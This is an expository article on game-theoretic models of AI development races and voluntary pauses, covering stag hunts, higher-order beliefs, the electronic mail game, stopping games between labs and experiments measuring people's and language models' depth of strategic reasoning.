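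For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with moderate uncertainty about the technology, the formulas from Roussel and colleagues give three ranges of C. Both states race if C is below about 0.76, and both pause if it is above about 2.16. Between those values, the game is a stag hunt, which the researchers call the "Trust" world. For pausing to be its better choice, a state needs to be about 70% confident that its rival will pause when C is 1, but only about 30% confident when C is 1.5.

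Unlike in Tan's model, restraint by one side reduces the danger even if the other side races, because the state that pauses still wins about a third of the time. A lone pause lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 10%. But when C is 1, it also lowers the pausing state's expected payoff from 0.275 to 0.219.

The middle range also depends on the states being closely matched. Suppose C is 1 and one state has a lead that would give it a 73% chance of winning if both made the same choice. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does, while the follower does best to race. This is the only equilibrium, with about a 7% chance of catastrophe, and more trust would not change either state's choice. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a lead is less of an obstacle because the follower can catch up before restraint begins.

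Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people now see losing control as worse. They point to open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes since 2023. These show growing concern, but C measures the harm of losing control relative to the value of winning. If governments have also come to value winning more, C may not have risen.

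### Why one lab's restraint may not spread

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) finds little hope for voluntary restraint among three labs. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to spend on capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A lab that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs, and each lab's research contributes a third of the danger when the labs move at the same pace.

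Gan assumes a racing case in which each lab spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. The best common rule for the labs would cut the share to 0.06%, lengthen takeoff to 69 months and lower the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab adopted that share, the other two would cut theirs to 35% and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That is 27% of the improvement from the common rule, so slowing down alone helps in Gan's model, but not in Fudenberg and Koh's when a firm is level with its rival.

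Restraint is not a second resting point, though, because each lab would gain by speeding up again if all three promised to follow the common rule. The labs choose their shares only once, so none can threaten to race if another breaks the promise. Gan acknowledges that letting labs respond to each other over time could change the results, and the calculations don't rule out other equilibria.

In Gan's model, too, the labs' paces can be either complements or substitutes. When one lab slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that every surviving lab keeps, where N is the number of labs. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two labs, any prize makes the rival slow down. With three labs, the prize must be more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times. The main example has three labs and a ratio of exactly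 three, so rivals don't respond to a very small cut in pace, but they slow down after a large one.

Safety progress also affects these labs differently. If safety research becomes 25% more productive, they race harder, raising capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%, but it would have fallen to 63% if they had kept their old pace. For Fudenberg and Koh's firms, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain because they can pace together along the threshold. Gan's labs have no such equilibrium to move to, so they use part of the extra safety to go faster.

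## What a rival can see and what it believes

In a stag hunt, a lab should hold back if it is confident enough that its rival will hold back too. The rival is making the same calculation, so the lab's confidence depends partly on what it thinks the rival expects. Game theorists call a belief about the facts, such as how dangerous a technology is, a first-order belief. A second-order belief is about someone else's first-order beliefs, a third-order belief is about their second-order beliefs, and so on. Beliefs above the first order are called higher-order beliefs.

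### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such beliefs could drive two sides into a war that neither wanted. He begins with a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man is about to shoot, or because he thinks the man expects him to shoot. Schelling saw the same danger between the United States and the Soviet Union, and asked whether a small temptation to strike first could grow as each side took account of the other's fears. The analysis is also a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*.

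In his main example, each side gets 1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20%, the other side can expect 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.7 from holding back and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 from attacking, so both sides plan to hold back. Each can work out that the other plans to hold back, so neither has anything further to fear, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%.

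The tipping point with these payoffs is 50%. If one side has a 51% chance of attacking by mistake, the other does better to attack first. The first side knows this, so both attack for certain. Below the tipping point, fear of the other side adds nothing to the original danger, however many rounds of reasoning each side does about what the other thinks.

Schelling needed two assumptions for this. The first is that both sides know the chances of a mistake, and each knows that the other knows. The second is that both hold back whenever that is the best outcome for both, even though a side does best to attack if its rival is sure to attack. He conceded that the second is doubtful if peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack.

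Fear does multiply if people react to it by becoming more likely to shoot rather than working out which action is better. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 5% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 10%. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, both settle at 50%, and if each adds all of it, both rise until war is certain. As with the labs' paces, the responses settle only if the product of the slopes is below 1.

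Calm governments can end up in the same position because of their warning systems. A warning system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and for a given budget, fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other. A government that becomes more afraid of an attack will accept more false alarms. That makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its rival a reason to accept more false alarms too. Both sides would be safer with less sensitive systems, but an agreement to use them would be hard to check because it concerns how much evidence each side would demand in a future emergency.

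A side can therefore gain by being visibly less able to attack. Suppose one side never attacks by mistake, but its rival has a 60% chance of doing so. The careful side gets 0.2 by attacking first and 0.1 by holding back, so it would attack. Its rival can see this and would attack too, leaving both with 0. If the careful side had no means of surprising its rival, it would gain nothing by attacking first, so it would hold back and get 0.1. Schelling similarly concluded from President Eisenhower's 1955 "open skies" proposal that a country that isn't planning a surprise attack should want its rival to see that for itself.

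### A hundred confirmations

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed how much can depend on the assumption that each side knows what the other knows. The version below applies the game to two AI labs, with payoffs ten times those in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2007).

Two labs use a training method that has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If it is dangerous, each lab gains 4 when both pause, but a lab that pauses alone loses 6. If it is safe, a lab that pauses always loses money. A lab that carries on gets 0 in every case. Lab A's tests show whether the method is dangerous. If it is, A's computer automatically sends B a message, B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 50% chance of being lost, and the exchange ends when one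 is.

If a lab knows the method is dangerous, it should pause only if it is more than 60% confident that the other lab will pause. The labs then reason as follows:

1. If A finds that the method is safe, it carries on.
2. If B hears nothing, there is a two-thirds chance that A found the method safe and a one-third chance that A's message went missing. A is therefore likely to carry on, so B carries on.
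3. If A reports a danger and gets no reply, there is a two-thirds chance that its message went missing and a one-third chance that B's reply did. B has therefore probably heard nothing and will carry on, so A carries on too.
4. If B has sent one confirmation and hears no more, it is in the same position with respect to A as A was in step 3, so it carries on.

The same argument applies after any number of messages, so the labs never pause.

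More reliable messages don't help. If only 1% go missing, the computers exchange 100 messages on average. But when a lab's latest message goes unanswered, there is a 50.25% chance that the message went missing and a 49.75% chance that the reply did. The lab needs 60% confidence that the other will pause, so it carries on.

If each lab gained 6 when both paused and lost 4 when it paused alone, it would need only 40% confidence that the other would pause, and the argument would fail at step 3. The labs could then both pause as soon as they knew about the danger, although it would still be an equilibrium for both to carry on. So missing messages prevent a joint pause here only because a lab loses more by pausing alone than it gains when both pause.

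A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A hundred confirmations give the labs about a hundred of these levels, but in the original game that helps them no more than one would. *Faulty Communication* extends the result to messages with more realistic timing and to more than two players. The result assumes that both labs follow the argument through every level, but people usually stop after a few.

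### When remote beliefs fade and when they decide

Weinstein and Yildiz published two results in 2007 about how much high-order beliefs matter. The first, in *Impact of higher-order uncertainty*, covers cases in which beliefs matter less as their order rises.

In the earlier Cournot example, each firm's best response is half the difference between 60 and its rival's output. If the figure of 60 is common knowledge, each produces 20. Suppose instead that firm 1 knows the figure but thinks firm 2 is sure that it is 72 and that everyone agrees. Firm 1 then expects firm 2 to produce 24, so it produces 18. If the error is one order higher, firm 1 thinks firm 2 knows the true figure but believes firm 1 is sure of 72. Firm 1 then expects firm 2 to produce 18, so it produces 21. With the error another order higher, firm 1 produces 19.5. Each time the error moves up an order, its effect on firm 1's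 output changes direction and halves.

Weinstein and Yildiz proved a general version of this. Suppose that when a player's expectations about the others change, its best response changes by at most b times as much, where b is below 1. Then beliefs above order k can move its equilibrium action by at most bᵏ times the range of its equilibrium actions. For beliefs above the tenth order, that limit is about 0.1% of the range when b is 0.5 and about 60% when b is 0.95.

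To predict an action to within 1% of the range, an analyst would need seven orders of beliefs in the first case and 90 in the second. Weinstein and Yildiz warn that this number may be too high to be useful. With several rivals, the slopes of the response to each one, ignoring signs, have to add up to less than 1, much as in the earlier test of whether responses settle. If the slope is above 1, each further order can matter more than the last.

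The second result covers games in which a player could justify more than one action. An action is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, and the others could justify those actions in the same way. In a stag hunt, both going slow and going fast are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz showed that for any rationalizable action and any number k, there are beliefs that almost match the player's actual ones up to order k but make that action the only rationalizable one. They assume that every action would be best in some conceivable circumstances, whatever the others did.

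They illustrate this with two versions of the electronic mail game. In the version above, the alternative to an ordinary danger was that the method was safe, and both labs carried on. In the second version, the alternative is a danger so great that a lab gains 2 even by pausing alone and 12 if both pause. By the same steps, both labs now always pause. Yet after many messages, the labs in both versions know that the danger is ordinary, that the other lab knows this, and so on for many levels. The versions differ only in what the labs think possible beyond those levels.

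An intelligence agency that knew each side's beliefs up to the tenth order therefore could not predict which equilibrium of a stag hunt they would reach. The same problem affects any theory that picks one equilibrium as more reasonable than another. Unless its prediction holds for every rationalizable action, it fails under some beliefs very close to the assumed ones.

News that both sides can see each other receive can change what they do even when it is vague. Weinstein and Yildiz describe an example, based on work by the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, in which two players decide whether to attack. Each has precise private evidence of whether an attack is worthwhile, and both see a much vaguer public signal. With the same private evidence, both hold back if the public signal is bad enough and attack if it is good enough. Players learn little about the attack itself from the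 public signal, but it helps each predict what the other will do.

It is less clear how often remote beliefs decide the outcome in practice. In the version of the mail game where both labs pause, the extreme danger has a 50% chance at the start. Weinstein and Yildiz acknowledge that if the extreme case has to be unlikely from the start, a small change in the game can make carrying on the only outcome, but it can't do the same for pausing. Penta (2012), in *Higher Order Uncertainty and Information*, objects that the theorem assumes players have no information about payoffs, an assumption he considers unnatural in many settings. A lab, for instance, usually knows a lot about its own costs.

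The number of rivals also affects how much higher-order beliefs matter. *Sensitivity of Equilibrium Behavior to Higher-Order Beliefs in Nice Games* (Weinstein and Yildiz, 2011) shows that in a Cournot market with many firms, an analyst cannot robustly rule out any output below the monopoly level. Two such firms can safely ignore each other's tenth-order beliefs, but a larger group may not be able to.

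### Why firms answer a visible stop

In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, a paper dated July 2026, the economists Fudenberg and Koh work out how far a race would go without an agreement if each firm could see the other stop.

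Two firms advance at the same fixed speed until they choose to stop, and a firm that stops can never restart. As in the pacing model, only the more advanced firm creates danger, and a disaster ends both firms' profits. Here the danger comes from building the technology, not from using it, so both firms can profit safely once they have both stopped.

At each point, a firm weighs how fast its profits would grow if it advanced against the risk of disaster per unit of time. The ceiling is the first point at which two level firms would each rather stop than advance, even if the other stayed where it was. If one firm stops there, the other sees this and knows that its rival will never move again, so it prefers to stop too. The first firm can therefore end the race by stopping. Carrying on would be worth less to it, even in the best case, where its rival stood still, so the technology does not pass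 the ceiling in any equilibrium.

There is also a floor, the point where a firm would stop if its rival had never left the start. The floor is never above the ceiling, because in this model a more advanced rival gives a firm at least as much reason to advance. The firms can't stop together below the floor in equilibrium, because either one would gain by going on a little longer.

In one example, the firms share a market, and the value of a firm's technology grows by a factor of e^(βx) when it reaches level x. A number γ measures how strongly market share depends on who is ahead. The risk per unit of time is λ₀e^(κT), where T is the leader's level. The ceiling is the level at which β + γ/2 equals this risk:

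Ceiling = (1/κ) ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀)

For the floor, γ/2 is replaced by γ/(e^(γT) + 1), which is smaller because a firm far ahead of its rival has less market share left to win. With β = 0.3, κ = 0.4 and λ₀ = 0.2, the formulas give:

| | No rivalry (γ = 0) | Rivalry (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Ceiling | 1.0 | 3.5 |
| Chance of disaster before the floor | 22% | 44% |
| Chance of disaster before the ceiling | 22% | 78% |

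If the firms could make a binding agreement on a common stopping point, they would choose 1.0 in both cases, because neither gains market share when they advance together. Rivalry therefore at least doubles the chance of disaster, even though both firms see everything and understand each other perfectly. The increase may be larger, because Fudenberg and Koh describe an equilibrium in which one firm always has the job of stopping first, and with γ = 1 both firms advance all the way to the ceiling.

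The ceiling no longer holds if firms can restart. The threat of restarting could help firms stop earlier, as in the pacing model, but it could also keep a race going past the ceiling.

The ceiling also depends on the danger ending when firms stop building. If the technology stays dangerous after both firms stop, stopping only prevents the risk from growing, so firms compare the growth of their profits with the growth of the risk. In the example with γ = 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, the ceiling then disappears. A higher level of risk even prolongs the race, because firms that expect to lose everything anyway have little to protect.

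### Slow news and doubtful rivals

A lab can't always tell that a rival has stopped training. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of this problem, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. With this delay, a firm that stops first falls behind until its rival finds out, and a disaster may happen before then.

In their numerical example, a racing pair meets disaster after one unit of time on average, and the ceiling is at the start, so the firms would do best to stop at once. Relative to current profits, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing forever is worth about 1.2. If news takes more than 15 units on average to reach the rival, racing until disaster is an equilibrium. At slightly shorter delays, a firm would stop first even though its rival has only about a 6% chance of finding out before disaster, because stopping together is worth so much more than racing.

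With faster news, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, though not necessarily immediately. Each firm would rather stop second, so both may continue for a while past the ceiling. Fudenberg and Koh show that, under further conditions on profits and risk, the average overshoot shrinks towards zero as news gets faster.

Firms may also doubt that their rival is rational. Suppose that each firm is rational with probability p and otherwise never stops, whatever it sees. Rational firms can now stop in two ways. They can both stop at an agreed moment without waiting for proof, or one can stop first and hope that the other responds. If news takes two units on average, the example has three zones of trust:

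- **Low trust (p below about 9%).** Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Medium trust (about 9% to 17%).** Rational firms may stop together at the start, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium.
- **High trust (above about 17%).** Stopping first is worthwhile against a rival that would otherwise race until it saw a stop. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the chance is limited. If p is 50%, it is at most about 4%.

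Faster news makes it more attractive to stop first, because a rational rival will respond sooner. But it also makes it cheaper to cheat on a joint stop by racing on until there is proof that the rival has stopped. The second effect raises the trust that a joint stop requires, while the first lowers the trust needed to stop alone. If p is about 8%, the outcome changes twice as news gets faster:

| Average delay | What happens |
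|---|---|
| More than 2.3 | Rational firms may stop together at once, or race forever |
| 0.56 to 2.3 | Both firms always race until disaster |
| Less than 0.56 | Rational firms may stop at once, and the chance that they race forever is limited |

An inspection scheme that cut the delay from 3 to 1 would therefore remove any chance of restraint, and a further cut to 0.5 would restore it. Whether more transparency helps or hurts depends on how much there already is.

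With these numbers, however, the reversal happens only in a narrow range of trust, with p between about 7% and 12%. Above that range, faster news never rules out stopping. Below about 5%, no speed of news prevents a race. Even at 8% with instant news, the guarantee is weak, because two rational firms could still race forever with a probability of up to 30%. The percentages are low because disaster is so likely in this example and a joint stop so valuable, so they are a poor guide to how much trust real labs would need.

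### Beliefs about resolve

States worry about whether rivals expect them to stand firm. Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021), in *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, argue that research on such reputations has mostly considered only first-order beliefs, where A stands firm and B concludes that A is resolute. But B may then become less willing to stand firm itself. If A expects this, A has more reason to stand firm, which makes B even less willing, and so on.

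Leaders acted on beliefs of this kind during the Cold War. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev exaggerated his country's missile strength, and American worries about a "missile gap" convinced him that the ruse had worked. He escalated tensions over Berlin because he assumed the Americans believed they were behind, and he backed down when he learned that they didn't. The Americans had corrected his mistake without changing their missile forces. They had leaked intelligence to NATO units that they knew Soviet agents had penetrated, so that it would reach him.

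Dafoe and colleagues measured the size of such effects in a survey experiment on "quasi-elites", a group meant to stand in for the officials who handle real crises. They split the effect of a reputation into a direct part, in which past firmness changes beliefs about a state's resolve, and a part that works through higher-order beliefs, or beliefs about beliefs. The second part made up 40 to 70 percent of the total effect.

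If each side's resolve responds linearly to the other's, this share equals the product of the two response slopes. A range of 40 to 70 percent would then make the total effect between 1.7 and 3.3 times the direct one. The feedback would make a reputation for resolve much more valuable without changing the sign of its effect. It would also fade fairly quickly. After five full rounds, it would fall to 1% of the direct effect if the product is 0.4, and to 17% if the product is 0.7.

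The survey is better evidence that people can reason this way than that leaders do. Respondents risk nothing by answering, and a question can prompt reasoning that a leader in a crisis would never start. Some scholars who study leaders' decisions doubt that reputations for resolve form at all, let alone that leaders reason about how the other side sees them.

*Revisiting Reputation* (2015) disputes the evidence for that view. A state's past actions can shape what others think its interests are, though critics often contrast reputation with interests. Studies of decisions during crises also miss cases in which a reputation stopped a crisis from starting. These points defend the direct part of the effect but leave open how much leaders add to it by reasoning about beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues supplement their survey with historical evidence, and the Berlin case suggests that both governments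 thought about what the other believed. But a few well-documented crises can't show how common such reasoning is, or whether it accounts for as much of a leader's decision as it did of the survey answers.

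## How many steps people, officials and AI models reason

In the electronic mail game, two labs that reason through every level never pause together, however many confirmations they exchange, but labs that stop after two or three levels might. To forecast what a rival will do, an analyst therefore has to estimate how many steps the rival will reason through, as well as what conclusion those steps lead to.

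### Levels in a guessing game

Economists often use a guessing game to count steps of reasoning. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. Two thirds of the average can't be above 66.7, so it makes no sense to guess higher than that. If nobody does, it makes no sense to guess above 44.4, and so on down to 0, which is the only equilibrium.

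People who haven't thought about the other players might pick any number, and their guesses would average 50. Someone who expects that should guess 33. Someone who expects everyone else to guess 33 should guess 22, and the next two steps lead to 15 and 10. In a level-k model, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically, and a player at any higher level chooses the best response to players one level below.

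Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed a variant in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* in which each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels. They described a population by its average number of steps, and found that an average of 1.5 fits the data from many games. That average implies the shares below, with the remaining 2% of players above level 4.

| Level | Share of players | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
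|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A level-2 player in the cognitive hierarchy thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1. The player therefore expects an average guess of 40 and guesses two-thirds of that, 26.7. Players who reason more steps guess only slightly lower, because they know that most people reason only a few steps.

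Nagel (1995) ran the game in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*. First-round guesses averaged 36.7, with clusters near 33 and 22, and nobody guessed 0. Two thirds of 36.7 is about 24.5, so a level-2 guess of about 22 would have missed the winning number by about two, and the equilibrium guess of 0 would have missed it by more than 24.

Players do best by reasoning one step further than the others, and any step beyond that moves their guess away from the winning number. When Nagel's groups repeated the game, their guesses fell, so the best guess fell too. An estimate of a rival's depth can go out of date as the rival gains experience.

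### Experiments that count the steps

In their survey *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* (2012), Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri report that most people take one to three steps of reasoning when they first meet a game. They add that shallow reasoning is often hard to notice because, in simple games, one or two steps lead to the same action as equilibrium reasoning. The difference appears only in more complex games.

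Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed *The 11–20 Money Request Game* to make steps of reasoning easy to see. Each of two players asks for between 11 and 20 shekels and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, which is level 1, the best reply to 19 is 18, which is level 2, and the best reply to 18 is 17, which is level 3. The table compares the choices of 108 students with the game's mixed equilibrium.

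| Request | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students (%) | 4 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Equilibrium (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |

Almost three quarters of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. Against this group, asking for 17 earns 23 shekels on average, because 30% of opponents ask for 18. Asking for 16 earns 22.4, but asking for 15 earns only 16.2, less than the 20 a player can get without reasoning about the opponent.

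The best responses in this game also form a loop. Nobody can undercut a request of 11, so the best response to it is 20, where the chain began. A player who took ten steps would therefore request 20, the same as a player who took none.

In *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, Kneeland (2015) measured depth of reasoning without assuming what a level-0 player does. She arranged four players in a ring, where each player's payoff depended on their own action and their neighbour's. The fourth player had an action that was best whatever anyone else did. She then changed only the fourth player's payoffs, so that a different action became best. The third player should respond if they believe that the fourth is rational. The second should respond only if they also believe that the third expects the fourth to switch, and so on round the ring.

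She found that 93% of people were rational in their own choices and 71% also believed that others were. The share fell to 44% with another level of belief and to 22% with one more. That last group took at least four steps, which is deeper than most estimates from guessing games. This may be because the ring breaks the problem into a few explicit choices, whereas a guessing game leaves people to find the steps themselves.

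People may stop reasoning early because they can't go further, or because they think that others won't. In *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, Grehl and Tutić (2015) tried to separate these explanations with 269 people in Leipzig. In their "dirty faces" game, each player is an X or an O and can see everyone's type except their own. The experimenters announce that there is at least one X. A player who sees no X must be one. A player who sees exactly one X should wait a turn. If that X doesn't claim to be one, they must see another X, who can only be the player who waited. Each additional X that a player sees adds a step of reasoning.

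People played this game with each other and with computers that they knew reasoned perfectly. Grehl and Tutić concluded that beliefs about the other players' rationality explained none of the limit on reasoning in this game. People who did well also tended to do well in a counting game that requires planning backwards from the end. In one version, two players race to 18 by taking turns to add 1, 2 or 3. The first player can force a win by making five correct choices, which bring the total to 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18.

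Earlier experiments also suggest that ability matters. In a guessing game with two players, two thirds of the average is always nearer to the lower number, so a guess of 0 can't lose. Players can work this out without predicting the other's guess, but Grehl and Tutić note that many people fail to find best responses even in games like this.

The depth of a person's reasoning can also vary with the situation. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) treat each further step as an effort that people make only if it seems worthwhile. They varied the bonus in a game like Arad and Rubinstein's and told players different things about their opponents. Players reasoned further when the bonus was larger, and their choices also depended on how sophisticated they thought the opponent was.

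A leader deciding whether to race a rival state has far more at stake than a student playing for a few shekels, and so may reason more steps ahead. The rival has just as much at stake and may do the same. If both sides reason one step deeper, the best depth also rises by one, so an analyst who adjusted the estimate for only one side would be off by one step.

### Where the count starts

A level-k forecast depends on what level 0 is assumed to do as well as the number of steps. Researchers usually assume that a level-0 player picks at random. For other games, Crawford and colleagues describe versions in which level 0 favours an eye-catching option or takes messages literally. They defend these choices as natural first guesses about what others will do. But a researcher who can choose both the starting point and the number of steps can fit a wide range of behaviour, and Crawford and colleagues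 acknowledge that the models need more tests for overfitting.

The 11–20 game mostly avoids this problem because the best response is 19 whether level 0 asks for 20 or picks at random. Asking for 19 against a random pick earns 21 on average.

In a stag hunt, by contrast, the starting point can decide the outcome. In the earlier example, a lab should go slow only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will go slow. A level-1 lab expects its rival to choose at random, which makes the chance of a slow rival 50%, so it goes fast. A level-2 lab expects a fast rival and goes fast too, as does every lab above it. If racing by either lab creates the shared danger from the same example, the threshold falls to one third. A level-1 lab then goes slow, and so does every lab above it.

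Both results assume that labs start by imagining a rival that chooses at random. If they start instead by assuming rivals will carry on as they are, and everyone is racing now, then labs at every level of reasoning go fast, even when the threshold is one third. If they start by taking a rival's promise to pause literally, labs at every level go slow. Because the starting assumption determines the choice at every level in these two cases, an analyst would learn more by finding out what each lab assumes about its rival by default than by estimating how many steps the lab reasons.

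### Forecasting a rival of unknown depth

Depth matters most when each step reverses the last. Suppose each of two labs offsets nine tenths of any change in its rival's pace, so the response slope is −0.9. Suppose also that a level-0 lab is one unit above the equilibrium pace. The deviations from equilibrium are then:

| Level | Deviation | Share of labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | 20% |
| 1 | −0.9 | 40% |
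| 2 | +0.81 | 30% |
| 3 | −0.73 | 10% |

An analyst who is sure that the rival is at level 1 will predict with confidence that it will be slower than in equilibrium. One who is sure that it is at level 2 will predict with equal confidence that it will be faster. With the shares in the table, the average deviation is:

0.2 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.81 − 0.1 × 0.73 = 0.01

The chance that the rival is faster than in equilibrium is exactly 50%. If one lab in a hundred were at level 1 instead of level 2, the average would be negative. No experiment measures the share of labs at each level that precisely. The analyst also doesn't know that level 0 is too fast, and if it were one unit too slow, every sign in the table would flip.

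The equilibrium is close to the average pace but is a poor forecast of any single lab's pace, since no level's pace is within 0.7 of it. It is a better forecast of the average across many labs. If 25 labs each had a level drawn at random from the table, their average pace would typically differ from the equilibrium by about 0.18.

Something similar may happen in experiments where people choose whether to enter a market that has room for only some of them. The number of entrants came so close to equilibrium that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called the result "magic". Crawford and colleagues show how a level-k model can explain it. People at different levels make opposite choices, so their errors cancel, and they can coordinate better than players who randomise as the equilibrium requires.

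Replacing the level-k model with a cognitive hierarchy changes the forecast again. With the same share of labs at each level, level-2 labs are 0.24 above the equilibrium pace and level-3 labs are 0.09 above it, because each allows for all the labs that reason fewer steps. The average deviation is now −0.08. In the level-k model, level-3 labs were well below the equilibrium pace.

If the slope were +0.9 instead, so that each lab copied nine tenths of its rival's change, the four level-k deviations would be 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Their average would be 0.88, and an analyst could be sure of the deviation's sign without knowing how many steps the rival reasons.

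The table also shows that taking one step too many can be worse than taking none. If the rival is at level 1, the best response is +0.81. A lab that takes no steps misses this by 0.19, while a lab that takes three misses it by 1.54. If a lab knows only the shares and not its rival's level, its best response is to the average of 0.01, which puts it almost exactly at the equilibrium. So the equilibrium pace can be a sensible choice for a lab even when it is a bad prediction of its rival's pace.

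### Officials and firms

Results from students who play for small prizes may not apply well to people who negotiate treaties. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation* (2014), Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues gave the same guessing games to 509 students and 92 members of the American policy and business elite. The elite group, which averaged 21 years' experience, included former members of Congress, trade negotiators and senior executives.

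Each person played six games with different multipliers, from one quarter to seven quarters. If the multiplier is M, level 1 guesses 50M and level 2 guesses 50M², up to the limit of 100. With a multiplier of one quarter, for example, the guesses are 12.5 and about 3. Several games show how many steps a person usually reasons better than a single guess, which could be lucky.

Most students were at level 0 or 1. Far fewer of the elites were at level 0, and more were at levels 1 and 2, though the two groups overlapped a good deal. The researchers counted anyone who reasoned more than two steps as level 2, so this study can't show how rare deeper reasoning is. *Elite Decisionmaking and International Law*, a later essay by Hafner-Burton about a group of more than 100 elites, describes levels above 2 as extremely rare.

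These scores reflect both players' ability and their expectations of their opponents. Everyone knew they were playing against their peers, and Hafner-Burton and colleagues point out that even Henry Kissinger should have acted as a level-1 player if he thought the others were guessing at random. The scores are therefore useful for predicting how officials will act towards other officials, but less useful for predicting how they would treat a rival they considered foolish or brilliant. The sample is also far from random, because the researchers recruited it through personal contacts. When they sent the same invitation to congressional staff who didn't know them, nobody replied.

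Deeper reasoning also went with greater willingness to cooperate. The researchers described a trade agreement that would be worth more to a country if others joined, which makes joining a strategic complement. Level-2 students rated themselves about 11 percentage points more likely to join than level-0 students did. Adding an enforcement clause to punish countries that broke the rules raised the stated likelihood of joining by only about 5 points. In their comments, level-2 players more often mentioned that their own decision might influence other countries. The pattern among elites was not significantly different. But the researchers assigned the enforcement clause at random and could not randomly assign depth of reasoning, so something else about the level-2 players may explain the larger gap.

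Firms in real markets also differ in how many steps they reason. In *Who Thinks about the Competition?*, Goldfarb and Xiao (2011) studied which American towns new telephone companies entered after a 1996 law opened local markets. Companies with more experienced and better-educated managers tended to enter markets with fewer competitors. Goldfarb and Xiao used a model to estimate how well each manager could predict what rivals would do, and these estimates helped to predict which companies later succeeded. Estimated ability rose after a wave of company failures.

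In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2019) used a cognitive hierarchy model to study how power companies in Texas bid to supply electricity. Companies strayed from equilibrium bidding to very different degrees. Larger companies and those with better-educated managers were more sophisticated.

These field estimates depend more on assumptions than the laboratory results do. Researchers can't see what a manager believed, so they infer it from a model of costs and profits. A company that seems naive may have had costs the model missed. Still, both studies found differences among professionals in the same market. The telephone study also suggests that shallow reasoning may matter most while an industry is young, before rivals have had time to learn or fail. Frontier AI development is a young industry in this sense, though its leaders have watched one another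 closely for years.

### Language models in games built to measure depth

Language models can carry out many more steps than people usually do, but they are not as good at judging how many to take. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, tested four models against rivals from level 0 to level 9. In the games they used, each of these levels leads to a different action, so an action shows how many steps of reasoning produced it.

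In many standard games, players who reason different numbers of steps can make the same choice. Suppose two negotiators divide a pool of items, and each one's best response is to claim whatever the other leaves. If a level-0 negotiator claims some bundle, a level-1 negotiator claims the rest and a level-2 negotiator claims the original bundle again, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0. Zhang and Sarkar altered familiar games because the usual answers might be in a model's training data.

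In one new game, five players sit in a ring and choose numbers from 1 to 20. The best responses run 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13 and then return to 20, so a model can't reach the right number just by continuing a simple downward pattern.

When the researchers told the models how deeply the rival reasoned, three of the four gave exactly the right response in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one step short against rivals that reasoned more deeply. The steps it did take were usually correct.

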